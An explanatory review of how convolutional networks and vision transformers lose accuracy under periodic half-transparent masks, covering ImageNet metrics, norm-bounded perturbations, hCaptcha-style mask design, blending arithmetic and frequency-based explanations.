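# Robustness of Vision Transformers and CNNs to Periodic Masks and Other Large Image Overlays

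## Image classifiers, small perturbations and large overlays

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of object classes. The best classifiers make about as few mistakes on clean photographs as a careful person does. They can do much worse when a half-transparent pattern covers the picture, even if a person can still name the object at once. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cover a photograph of a red fox with a four-by-four grid of triangles, each with a second triangle nested in it, at about half opacity. A person can still easily recognize the fox, but the classifier returns another class.

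The same grid also harms other models, but to very different degrees. Zimmerli and colleagues laid it over the 50,000 photographs of a standard test set and measured the share of each model's correct answers that became wrong. Among convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the share was 92.2% for ResNet50 and 15.9% for ConvNeXt-L. Among vision transformers (ViTs), it was 58.5% for ViT-B/16 and 7.9% for SwinV2-L. These results only partly support the common claim that transformers are more robust, because ViT-B/16 kept a larger share of its correct answers than ResNet50 but a smaller share than ConvNeXt-L. The models also differ in size and training data. ResNet50 has 25.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 1.2 million photographs, while ConvNeXt-L and SwinV2-L each have 198 million parameters and learned from 14 million photographs. The four results therefore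 can't show how much of the difference is due to architecture.

### What a classifier returns

For each photograph, the model computes a score for every class on its list. A standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as likelihoods, and the model's answer is the class with the highest number. The list normally has no entry for "none of these" or "too cluttered to tell", so the model assigns one of the listed classes even to a photograph of a fox overlaid with triangles.

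The list of classes in most of this research comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web with labels checked by paid crowd workers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, put the full collection at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The organisers of an annual competition that began in 2010 selected a subset of 1,000 classes. Since 2012, this subset has had 1,281,167 training images and 50 validation images per class, 50,000 in total. Researchers who write "ImageNet" or "ImageNet-1k" nearly always mean this subset, and they call the larger collection "ImageNet-21k". Some of the 1,000 classes are very specific, including 120 dog breeds.

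Each image carries a single label even if it shows several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm has no way to tell which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore let each algorithm give five answers and counted the image as correct if any of them matched. Acc@1 and Acc@5, the usual measures of accuracy, follow from this rule:

$$\mathrm{Acc@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i\in T_k(x_i)\,\big]$$

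Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ images, $y_i$ is its true class, $T_k(x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Plain "accuracy" means Acc@1.

Progress by this measure was fast. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error (one minus Acc@5) as 28.2% in 2010 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Neither measure accounts for how wrong a prediction is, so mistaking one dog breed for another counts the same as mistaking a dog for a container ship.

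ImageNette is a much smaller set that Jeremy Howard made in 2019 for quick experiments. It keeps ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), church, parachute, golf ball, chain saw, gas pump, garbage truck, cassette player and French horn. A model's score on it depends heavily on which class names the model may choose from. Random guessing gives an Acc@1 of 10% and an Acc@5 of 50% with only the ten names, but 0.1% and 0.5% with all 1,000. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with people on ImageNette, they restricted both to the ten names.

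### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A CNN passes the photograph through a stack of layers. In the first layer, a filter, which is a small grid of learned numbers a few pixels wide, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer slides its own filters over the resulting maps. The maps shrink from layer to layer, so each value in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph. The network averages each of the final maps and computes the class scores from these averages. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out that this design builds two assumptions into every layer. The first is locality,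 which means that neighbouring pixels are related, and the second is translation equivariance, which means that when a pattern moves across the image, the response moves with it and otherwise stays the same.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the ViT, which mostly does without these assumptions. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. An image 224 pixels on a side with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector called a token, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model also includes one extra token that belongs to no patch, and it computes the class scores from this token after the last layer. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' contents, so two patches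 in opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer on. Between attention layers, a small network processes each token separately.

A ViT must learn from data most of what is built into a CNN's architecture, which takes a lot of data. The ViTs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k alone were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but those trained on 14 to 300 million images matched or outperformed the ResNets. This need for data has complicated comparisons ever since. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that ViTs are robust often relied on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

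Five more names come up throughout the literature on masks, and they are not all names for the same sort of thing:

- ResNet is an architecture, a CNN in which each block adds its result to its own input, which makes very deep networks practical to train.
- ConvNeXt is an architecture, a CNN from 2022 that takes over many design choices from transformers.
- Swin is an architecture, a transformer that computes attention inside small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.
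- CLIP is a training method, which fits an image network and a text network together so that a photograph and its caption end up with similar vectors.
- DINOv2 is a training method, which trains ViTs without any labels, on 142 million selected images.

A CLIP model can use either a ResNet or a ViT as its image encoder, so a table that lists "CLIP" next to "ResNet" isn't necessarily comparing different architectures.

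CLIP models also classify images differently, because they have no built-in list of classes. Zimmerli and colleagues put each of the 1,000 class names into the phrase "a photo of a …", used the text network to convert each phrase to a vector, and chose the class whose vector best matched the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained specifically on those classes. Some other networks that learned without labels need an extra part to classify images. For DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2, Zimmerli and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of it with ImageNet's labels.

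### Small perturbations

Most research on deliberate attacks has dealt with changes far smaller than a grid of triangles. An early example on ImageNet, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adds a layer of noise too faint to notice, and the answer of GoogLeNet, a CNN, changes. The noise is anything but random. For each pixel value the method works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves every value by the same tiny step $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

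$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise, $J$ measures the model's error on image $x$ with true class $y$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest.

This noise is one case of a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size stays under a fixed limit. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, both written as long lists of colour values between 0 and 1, the condition is $\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

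$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|,\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

An L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value in an image, but none by more than $\epsilon$. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes differently. In a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a person would probably not notice one value changing by 0.5 or all of them changing by 0.01. The first change has an L-infinity size of 0.5 and an L2 size of 0.5, while the second has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9.

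*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reasons the field settled on small perturbations with exact limits. A small enough change presumably leaves the true class alone, so nobody has to relabel thousands of altered pictures by eye. An exact limit also makes it possible to refute a claim of robustness by experiment, and it makes models comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, based on L-infinity limits, L2 limits and a set of common corruptions. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

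Carlini and colleagues, who promoted the rule, call it "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, although a model that resists tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones.

### Large changes that keep the meaning

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would need a change to an image to be invisible. One of their examples is a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will tolerate it as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation, which can be any change, however obvious, that leaves the picture showing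 what it showed before.

*Seeing Through the Mask* (Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA's distortion can be obvious as long as people can still solve the puzzle, and they can easily look past a regular pattern such as a grid of circles. A white shape at half opacity shifts a black pixel by half the brightness range, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit used in norm-bounded research.

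The two kinds of change differ in more than size. The gradient method computes new noise for each image from the internals of a particular model, so it approximates a worst case. A periodic mask is the same for every image and model, so a test with it measures one fixed case, and a model that does well under one grid may not do well under another. SwinV2-L lost 7.9% of its correct answers under the triangles used on the fox, but 47.2% when Zimmerli and colleagues switched to a denser grid of hexagons at the same opacity. Carlini and colleagues' one-way argument doesn't settle such cases, because it concerns attackers who can keep looking for a change that works.

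Everyday corruptions such as blur, fog, snow and camera noise resemble masks in that they are often plainly visible and are not tailored to a model. They can also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. But robustness to one unfamiliar distortion does not necessarily extend to another. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) cites earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on distorted images helped with those distortions but not with types left out of the training.

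### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of damage is the accuracy drop, the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on altered ones:

$$\text{drop}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}$$

The drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and 60 once a mask covers them, its accuracy drops by 30 points, or a third of its clean accuracy. A model that goes from 60 to 30 also drops by 30 points, but it loses half of its clean accuracy.

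The attack success rate (ASR) takes the model's starting point into account. If $S$ is the set of images that the model $C$ classified correctly when clean, and $A(x)$ is the altered version of image $x$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x))\neq y\big]$$

In the example, the ASR is one third if every image the model gets right under the mask is one it also got right before. But if two of the ten images it first got wrong come out right under the mask, only 58 of the original 90 are still right, and the ASR is 32/90, or 35.6%. For a few of their tests, Zimmerli and colleagues had to use the cruder ratio, the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Where they could compute both, the ratio was on average 3.09 points lower than the ASR.

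The choice of measure matters less when two models have similar clean accuracy. ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 had clean accuracies of 80.0% and 80.3%, so the gap between them under the fox's grid is real on either measure. The cause of the gap is harder to identify because the ViT was larger and was trained on far more images.

*In Transformer We Trust?* criticizes the early comparisons but still credits ViTs with an advantage under natural noise and in unfamiliar domains. An advantage of this kind, or one under small adversarial noise, might carry over to large regular patterns, since masks, like everyday corruptions, are visible and not tailored to the model. Geirhos and colleagues' result is a reason to test this directly.

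## How a periodic mask is made and how much it changes an image

A program makes a masked image by drawing a pattern and blending it into the photograph pixel by pixel. It applies the same formula to each colour value:

$$x'=(1-ac)\,x+ac\,m$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's original value, $x'$ is its new value, $m$ is the mask's colour at that point and $a$ is the opacity. The coverage $c$ is 1 where a shape covers the pixel and 0 in the gaps. The photograph is unchanged in the gaps ($x'=x$), and under a shape the new value is a weighted average of the photograph and the mask.

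Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 200 under a black shape at 50% opacity becomes 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100. That is a change of 100 levels, while the usual L-infinity limits are 4 or 8. Under a white shape at the same opacity, the pixel would become 227.5, a change of 27.5. The change is always $a(m-x)$, so it depends on the photograph as well as the mask. A shape barely changes pixels close to its own colour, such as a dark coat under a black shape or snow under a white one. A coloured shape changes red, green and blue separately. Pure red at 50% opacity over a light grey pixel raises the red value from 200 to 227.5 and lowers green and blue to 100, which turns the pixel reddish pink.

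Blending also reduces the contrast of the picture underneath. If two pixels with values $p$ and $q$ lie under the same shape, their difference shrinks from $p-q$ to $(1-a)(p-q)$, whatever the mask's colour. At 50% opacity, an edge of 60 levels in the photograph becomes an edge of 30. The outline of the shape also adds a new edge, a step of 100 levels in the black-shape example, so the strongest edges in a masked image can belong to the mask.

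Below full opacity, most of the photograph's information remains. Anyone who knows the mask's position, colour and opacity can undo the blending with $x=(x'-am)/(1-a)$. Rounding to whole numbers causes a small loss, since it reduces 256 levels to about 128 at 50% opacity and about 86 at 67%. At 100% opacity, the formula would divide by zero, and the covered parts of the photograph are lost.

### Measuring the change

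The L2 distance between the original and the masked image follows from the blending formula:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=a\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i c_i\,(m_i-x_i)^2}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value is 0.5 and black shapes at 50% opacity cover half the image, then 75,264 values change by 0.25 each, and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{75{,}264\times 0.25^2}$, or about 69. A common L2 limit for ImageNet photographs is about 3, which would allow the same change in only 144 values. That is 48 pixels, or a square about 7 pixels on a side.

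The L2 distance between the original and masked images is proportional to the mask's opacity. It grows only with the square root of the covered area, so covering twice as much of a uniform image raises it by about 41%. The L-infinity distance doesn't depend on the area.

Neither distance depends on how the changes are arranged. Random noise that raises or lowers every value in the grey image by 0.177 also gives an L2 distance of about 69, although it looks nothing like a grid.

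### Repetition and frequency

The difference between a grid and noise is easier to describe in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, smooth ripples of light and dark that run across it in various directions. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up fine detail. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of every wave, which can be used to work out how much of the image's variation, or energy, lies at each frequency.

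A repeating pattern concentrates its energy at a few frequencies. If four dark and four light stripes of equal width alternate across an image 224 pixels wide, the wave with four cycles accounts for about 81% of the variation in brightness, and the wave with twelve cycles for another 9%. The remaining waves sharpen the edges of the stripes. Random noise along a line of 224 pixels spreads its energy over all 112 available frequencies, averaging about 0.9% at each.

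The same holds for a grid that repeats in two directions. If seven identical shapes fit across the image and seven down it, the pattern repeats every 32 pixels and can contain only waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both multiples of seven. These make up one in 49 of all possible waves. For a four-by-four grid, the share is one in 16.

Because the pattern is regular, someone who has seen one 32-pixel tile of the seven-by-seven grid knows what the mask looks like in the other 48. Jabary and colleagues expected people to look past a grid for this reason, but they did not test this and left a detailed human evaluation for future work.

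A program can't fully remove a blended mask by deleting the grid's frequencies, however. Multiplying out the blending formula gives

$$x'=x-ac\,x+ac\,m$$

If the shapes all have the same colour, the last term contains only the pattern's few frequencies. The middle term is the photograph multiplied by the pattern, and multiplying two waves produces new waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies. For example, multiplying a detail with ten cycles across the image by a grid wave with seven gives waves with seventeen and three cycles. The masked image therefore contains shifted copies of the photograph's frequencies, most of which fall between the multiples of seven. With a black mask, $m$ is zero, so the middle term is the only change to the image.

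### The hCaptcha masks

The first family of masks imitates the coloured shapes that hCaptcha, a CAPTCHA service, lays over some of its puzzle images. Jabary and colleagues collected 1,600 of these images from the web, labelled them by hand and ran several classifiers on them. The best classified 94.39% correctly. Among the misclassified images, the team found both faint noise and plainly visible geometric overlays.

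The researchers made four masks. Circle, Diamond and Square copy hCaptcha's patterns, and Knit is their own variation on Diamond in which the shapes may overlap. They left out a fifth pattern, made of words, because earlier research had found text overlays easy to counter. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, also describes a harder hCaptcha puzzle that embeds objects in cloud-like noise and sometimes adds geometric masks on top. Jabary set it aside because it had too many variables, so the four masks represent only hCaptcha's simpler puzzles.

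The research gives opacity on two scales, which are easy to confuse. Drawing software often uses a setting from 0 to 255, and dividing it by 255 gives the percentage. Jabary and colleagues cut off the decimals in some of their tables instead of rounding:

| Setting (0–255) | Opacity | Figure in the 2024 tables |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6% | 19% |
| 80 | 31.4% | 31% |
| 110 | 43.1% | 43% |
| 140 | 54.9% | 54% |
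| 170 | 66.7% | 66% |

Other tables in the same paper use round percentages from 10% to 50%. Zimmerli and colleagues keep the 0–255 scale, so their "Circle 50" mask has about 20% opacity. Their settings of 64, 96 and 128 correspond to about 25%, 38% and 50%.

### Choosing the settings

To find effective settings, Jabary and colleagues ran a grid search, which means that they tried every combination of a set of chosen values. They varied three things:

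- opacity;
- density, a number from 0 to 100 that controls both how many shapes fit in a row or column and how they nest;
- the strength of added gradient noise, made with the one-step method described earlier.

They tried each combination on 5 to 20 ImageNet photographs, using a single CLIP model with a ViT image encoder. They looked for masks that greatly reduced the model's accuracy while keeping image quality high by a numerical measure. For each level of accuracy loss, they picked the examples with the highest quality, fitted a straight line through them, and focused on the settings above the line.

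The search favoured a density of 70 and opacities from 50 to 170 on the 0–255 scale. Adding gradient noise to the masks generally made the results worse. The search rewarded image quality as well as damage to accuracy, and noise lowers image quality, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that the model was more accurate with noise.

Jabary's thesis reports somewhat different results. A first search pointed to high densities and to opacities between 50 and 200, with Diamond as the best compromise between damage and quality. A second search, on Diamond masks with and without noise, gave its best results without noise, at a density of 50 and an opacity of 150 or 170. The disagreement between densities of 50 and 70 is probably unimportant, because one changed answer moves the accuracy by 5 percentage points with 20 photographs per combination, and by 20 points with five. A search this small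 can find a workable range but can hardly distinguish neighbouring densities. It also tuned the masks on one model, and when the team later tested several models, Circle did more damage than Diamond on average.

### The perceptual-quality score

Since a mask is far outside the usual norm limits, Jabary and colleagues needed another way to say how much of the picture survives. They used a weighted sum of four standard measures, which the thesis writes as

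$$Q=0.15\,\text{Cosine}+0.25\,\text{PSNR}+0.35\,\text{SSIM}+0.25\,\text{LPIPS}$$

Cosine similarity treats each image as a vector, a long list of numbers, and compares the directions of the two vectors. Applied to pixel values, it does not change when one image is darkened by scaling every value by the same factor. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the average squared change per value and is measured in decibels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images.

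The formula can't be right exactly as it stands, because its terms have different scales and one of them runs the wrong way. LPIPS is a distance: it is zero for identical images and grows as they diverge, so adding it would raise the "quality" of a badly altered picture. PSNR has the opposite direction but a much larger scale. For values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

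where MSE is the mean squared change. In the grey example, half the values change by 0.25, so the MSE is 0.03125 and the PSNR is about 15 decibels. With its weight of 0.25, this term alone would add about 3.8 to the score. But the quality scores that Jabary and colleagues report for their masks run from 0.07 to 0.54, so they must have rescaled PSNR before adding it. They presumably reversed LPIPS too, for instance by using one minus the distance, but neither the paper nor the thesis gives the conversion.

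The lowest scores suggest that the calculation involves more than this. At 67% opacity, the grey image with its black shapes has a pixel cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original, which would add 0.13 to the score. Circle masks at that opacity have a total score of 0.07, so either the team computed or rescaled the cosine term differently, or another term was negative. Without the conversion, nobody can recompute the scores from the formula or treat 0.4 as a known level of visibility. The team also chose the weights to balance the four measures rather than fitting the score to people's judgements.

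The score is still somewhat useful for comparing masks within the same experiment, though it depends mostly on opacity and less on the mask's shape. It falls by 0.36 to 0.38 for each shape as the opacity setting rises from 50 to 170. At any one opacity, the four shapes differ by at most 0.12, with Circle lowest and Knit highest.

The same table also gives a combined score, which is less informative. It adds the quality to the average number of places the true class falls in the models' rankings. For Circle at setting 170, it adds 0.07 to about 311, so quality has almost no influence. The thesis reprints the table but defines the combined score as quality minus a measure of remaining accuracy. That measure equals 0.5 when the mask does no harm and approaches 0 when a nearly perfect classifier fails completely. If an untouched photograph has a quality of 1, it therefore scores 0.5. A mask that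 made the classifier fail on every image would need a quality above 0.5 to beat that score, and in the table only Knit at the lowest opacity has a quality that high.

### Polygon masks

The masks in the second family are also grids of shapes, but their settings are easier to read and to vary one at a time. Jabary introduced them in the thesis for tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each grid had 2, 4 or 10 positions per row and column, and each position held one to four concentric shapes with 3, 4, 6 or 10 sides. Every combination came in coloured and monochrome versions, for a total of 96 masks.

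Jabary tested the candidate masks on a modified ResNet to narrow them down. Coloured masks did much more damage than monochrome ones at every opacity and number of sides. The number of sides made little difference, though triangles were the most harmful overall. Jabary kept three masks for the main tests, all with coloured triangles nested in pairs, at 2, 4 and 10 per row and column.

For these masks, Jabary stopped using the quality score and inspected the images by eye. Among powers of two, 128 (about 50%) was the highest opacity at which the class was still identifiable every time, though only contours and rough edges remained visible. This informal check covered images from only ten classes, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone else could pick the right dog breed out of ImageNet's 120.

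Zimmerli and colleagues adopted this family and named each mask with three numbers and a colour scheme. The numbers are, in order, the number of sides of each polygon, the number of polygons per row and column, and the number of concentric polygons at each position. For example, "6-7-2 C1" is a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons, with two concentric hexagons at each position, in colour scheme C1. The grid over the red fox is 3-4-2 C1. The name does not include the opacity, which has to be given separately. Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on how much a mask could change an image.

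C1, C2 and C3 are different colour schemes, but C4 is a mask rotated by 45 degrees. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the rotated mask leaves part of the image uncovered, so the rotation probably changes the coverage as well as the angle. If a model does better under C4 than under the upright grid, the reason may simply be that more of the photograph is visible.

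## How each architecture processes a masked image

A CNN and a ViT both start by taking weighted sums of pixel values, so simple arithmetic gives the mask's exact effect on their first layers. Its effect on later layers is harder to work out. Researchers have measured some of it, but explanations of the rest are only plausible.

### Edges in a convolutional network

Suppose a first-layer filter with weights $w_k$ lies entirely inside a shape of one colour. For a single colour channel, its output is

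$$\sum_k w_k x'_k=(1-a)\sum_k w_k x_k+a\,m\sum_k w_k$$

According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), the early filters of trained CNNs mostly look like oriented bandpass filters, which respond to edges or stripes of a certain angle and width. The weights of such a filter add up to about zero, so the flat colour $m$ contributes almost nothing, leaving the filter's normal response to the photograph multiplied by $1-a$.

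At a shape's outline, the filter also responds to the outline. In the earlier example of a black shape at 50% opacity, this response would be more than three times as strong as the response to the photograph's own weakened edge.

Because of translation equivariance, this response recurs wherever the outline does. The four-by-four grid of nested triangles on the fox image has 96 sides, and a seven-by-seven version has 294. A ResNet averages its final maps over all positions, so a response that recurs across the image probably contributes more to the average than one that comes only from the fox.

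### Aliasing

ResNet50 halves the resolution of its feature maps five times, from 224 positions per row to 7. Halving can cause aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new resolution turns into a coarser one. For example, if stripes repeat every three pixels and a layer keeps every second pixel, the resulting pattern repeats every six original pixels. More generally, a wave with $f$ cycles is indistinguishable from one with $n-f$ cycles when each is sampled at $n$ points.

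The basic repeat of a four-by-four or seven-by-seven grid is too coarse to alias in the early layers, although the sharp edges of the shapes contain much finer waves. The final map has only seven samples per row, so four cycles could appear as three, and seven would give the same value at every sample. A much denser grid could alias sooner. Jabary's densest CIFAR-10 mask has ten shapes across 32 pixels, and the first halving of resolution would turn its ten cycles into six.

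These figures describe plain sampling, but a real network also filters its feature maps between halvings. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) cite evidence that CNNs become more accurate if they smooth their feature maps before reducing the resolution. This is consistent with aliasing doing some harm on ordinary images, but neither Jabary and colleagues nor Zimmerli and colleagues tested what role it plays when images are masked.

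### Normalisation

ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a map:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. At test time, the network uses averages stored during training, which normally includes no masked images. If a mask changes a channel's actual mean to $\mu'$ and its standard deviation to $\sigma'$, the normalised values have mean $(\mu'-\mu)/\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma'/\sigma$, instead of 0 and 1 (taking $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$).

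The next step in a ResNet often sets negative values to zero. If the values follow a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0, half of them stay unchanged, but with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 75% do. The following layer then receives a different mixture of values from the one it was trained on.

ViTs use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and standard deviation from each token instead of using stored values. ConvNeXt does something similar, so a mismatch with stored statistics would be a weakness of ResNets and similar networks, not of all CNNs. This explanation rests on reasoning alone. It could be tested by recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on masked images, leaving all the weights unchanged, and measuring how much accuracy returns.

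### Tokens in a vision transformer

A ViT turns patch $p$ into the token $t_p=Ex_p+b+s_p$. Here $x_p$ lists the patch's pixel values, $E$ is the learned matrix, $b$ is a constant and $s_p$ marks the position. Inserting the blending formula gives

$$t'_p=t_p-a\,E(c_p\odot x_p)+u_p,\qquad u_p=a\,E(c_p\odot m_p)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The subtracted term is the part of the photograph that the mask takes away. The added component $u_p$ depends only on the mask, and it is zero if the mask is black.

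Along one row of pixels, the mask contributes $M(z)=c(z)\,m(z)$ at pixel $z$. If the mask repeats every $T$ pixels, then $M(z+T)=M(z)$. The patch in column $k$ starts at pixel $kP$, so its $i$-th pixel receives $M(kP+i)$. When $T=P$, or when any whole number of repeats fits into a patch, this equals $M(i)$ for every $k$. The same argument applies down the columns, so every token gets the same added component $u_p$.

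For any other period, the component depends on where in the mask's cycle the patch begins. If $T$ is a whole number of pixels, there are $T/\gcd(P,T)$ possible starting points in each direction, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With 16-pixel patches, a mask that repeats every 32 pixels has two starting points per direction and up to four different components. A mask that repeats every 56 pixels, such as a four-by-four grid on a 224-pixel image, has seven starting points per direction and up to 49 different components.

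An identical component in every token isn't necessarily harmless. Attention compares a query vector $q_i$, computed from one token, with a key vector $k_j$ from another, and converts the scores $q_i\cdot k_j$ into weights that add up to one over all $j$. Leaving aside layer normalisation, adding $u$ to every token adds some $q_u$ to each query and some $k_u$ to each key:

$$(q_i+q_u)\cdot(k_j+k_u)=q_i\cdot k_j+q_u\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot k_u+q_u\cdot k_u$$

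The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel when the softmax turns scores into weights. The $q_u\cdot k_j$ term remains and shifts attention towards tokens whose keys match the mask's query. If the mask's component varies from patch to patch, $k_u$ varies too and its terms no longer cancel, so the attention weights can vary with the grid.

*AttentionViz* (2023) gives some evidence that trained ViTs respond in this way. The paper tested a ViT with 32-pixel patches on images of simple waves and found an attention head, one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer, that separated tokens by the waves' frequency and angle. Another head grouped black-and-white patches by brightness, and a third grouped colourful patches by hue. A mask changes all of these properties, but the experiment did not include masks.

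### Why missing patches are a different test

ViTs can often tolerate the removal of some of an image's patches. Suppose that in the first attention layer, two tokens have attention weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the tokens holding the other 0.5 are removed. The two weights become 0.6 and 0.4, so their ratio is unchanged, and the contents of the two tokens also stay the same.

A periodic mask usually changes every token in a vision transformer, so that each contains a mixture of photograph and mask. Some tokens stay clean only if the gaps in the mask are large enough to hold whole patches. A half-transparent grid may preserve more of the photograph than deleting half the patches would, but the network must separate the photograph from the grid before it can use what remains.

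Training may widen the difference. Park and Kim used common techniques that erase rectangles from images or fill them with parts of other images, so their models were trained on images with missing regions. They also used mixup, which blends two whole photographs. The blended image is closer to an overlay but has no sharp, regularly repeating shapes. A model's tolerance of missing patches is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate masks.

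### Sensitivity to frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added repeating waves to test images, one at a time, and measured the error rate of CNNs for each wave frequency and direction. All the waves had the same L2 norm. They tested a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet's validation images and a Wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer than a standard ResNet, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

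With ordinary training, both networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the waves had an L2 size of 15.7 per colour channel, so on a 224-pixel image they rose and fell by about 25 brightness levels. Some of them cut accuracy from 76.2% to below 30%. At a size of 24, or about 39 levels, some cut it below 10%, although the images' content remained recognizable. Half-opaque shapes can change pixels by much more, so a mask's strongest waves can easily be as large.

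Training can change which corruptions a model handles well, even when the architecture stays the same. When Yin and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 92.3% under shot noise, a grainy corruption, but fell from 90.0% to 71.9% under fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% under altered contrast. A blended mask adds sharp edges and lowers contrast, so training with noise could help a model handle the edges but hurt its accuracy under the lower contrast.

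The strength of each frequency doesn't fully explain a distortion's effect either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog, and accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two distortions with matching frequencies can still differ in how their waves line up and how they depend on the photograph, and both matter for a blended mask.

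Park and Kim trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT from scratch for 300 epochs with the same kind of data augmentation. Differences between the two are therefore more likely to come from architecture than in comparisons that use heavily pre-trained ViTs. They applied the Fourier transform to each network's feature maps and compared high with low frequencies. The ViT's attention layers almost always reduced high frequencies, except early in the network. Its MLPs, which process each token separately, amplified them, as did the ResNet's convolutions.

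They then added random noise in narrow frequency bands to the input images. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet most, while the ViT was robust to it but vulnerable to low-frequency noise. They attribute the difference to attention, which takes a weighted average over positions and so acts as a smoothing filter.

A pattern that is coarse in pixels can be high-frequency in a ViT's token map. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14 tokens per row, so the finest wave the token map can hold has seven cycles. A seven-by-seven grid therefore alternates from one token to the next, which should make it the easiest for attention to smooth out. But ViT-B/16 did worse on the denser grid, with its ASR rising from 58.5% under Zimmerli and colleagues' four-by-four triangles to 80.6% under seven-by-seven triangles. Smoothing can't restore a photograph that is already mixed with the mask, and the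 early attention layers may strengthen the grid before later ones weaken it.

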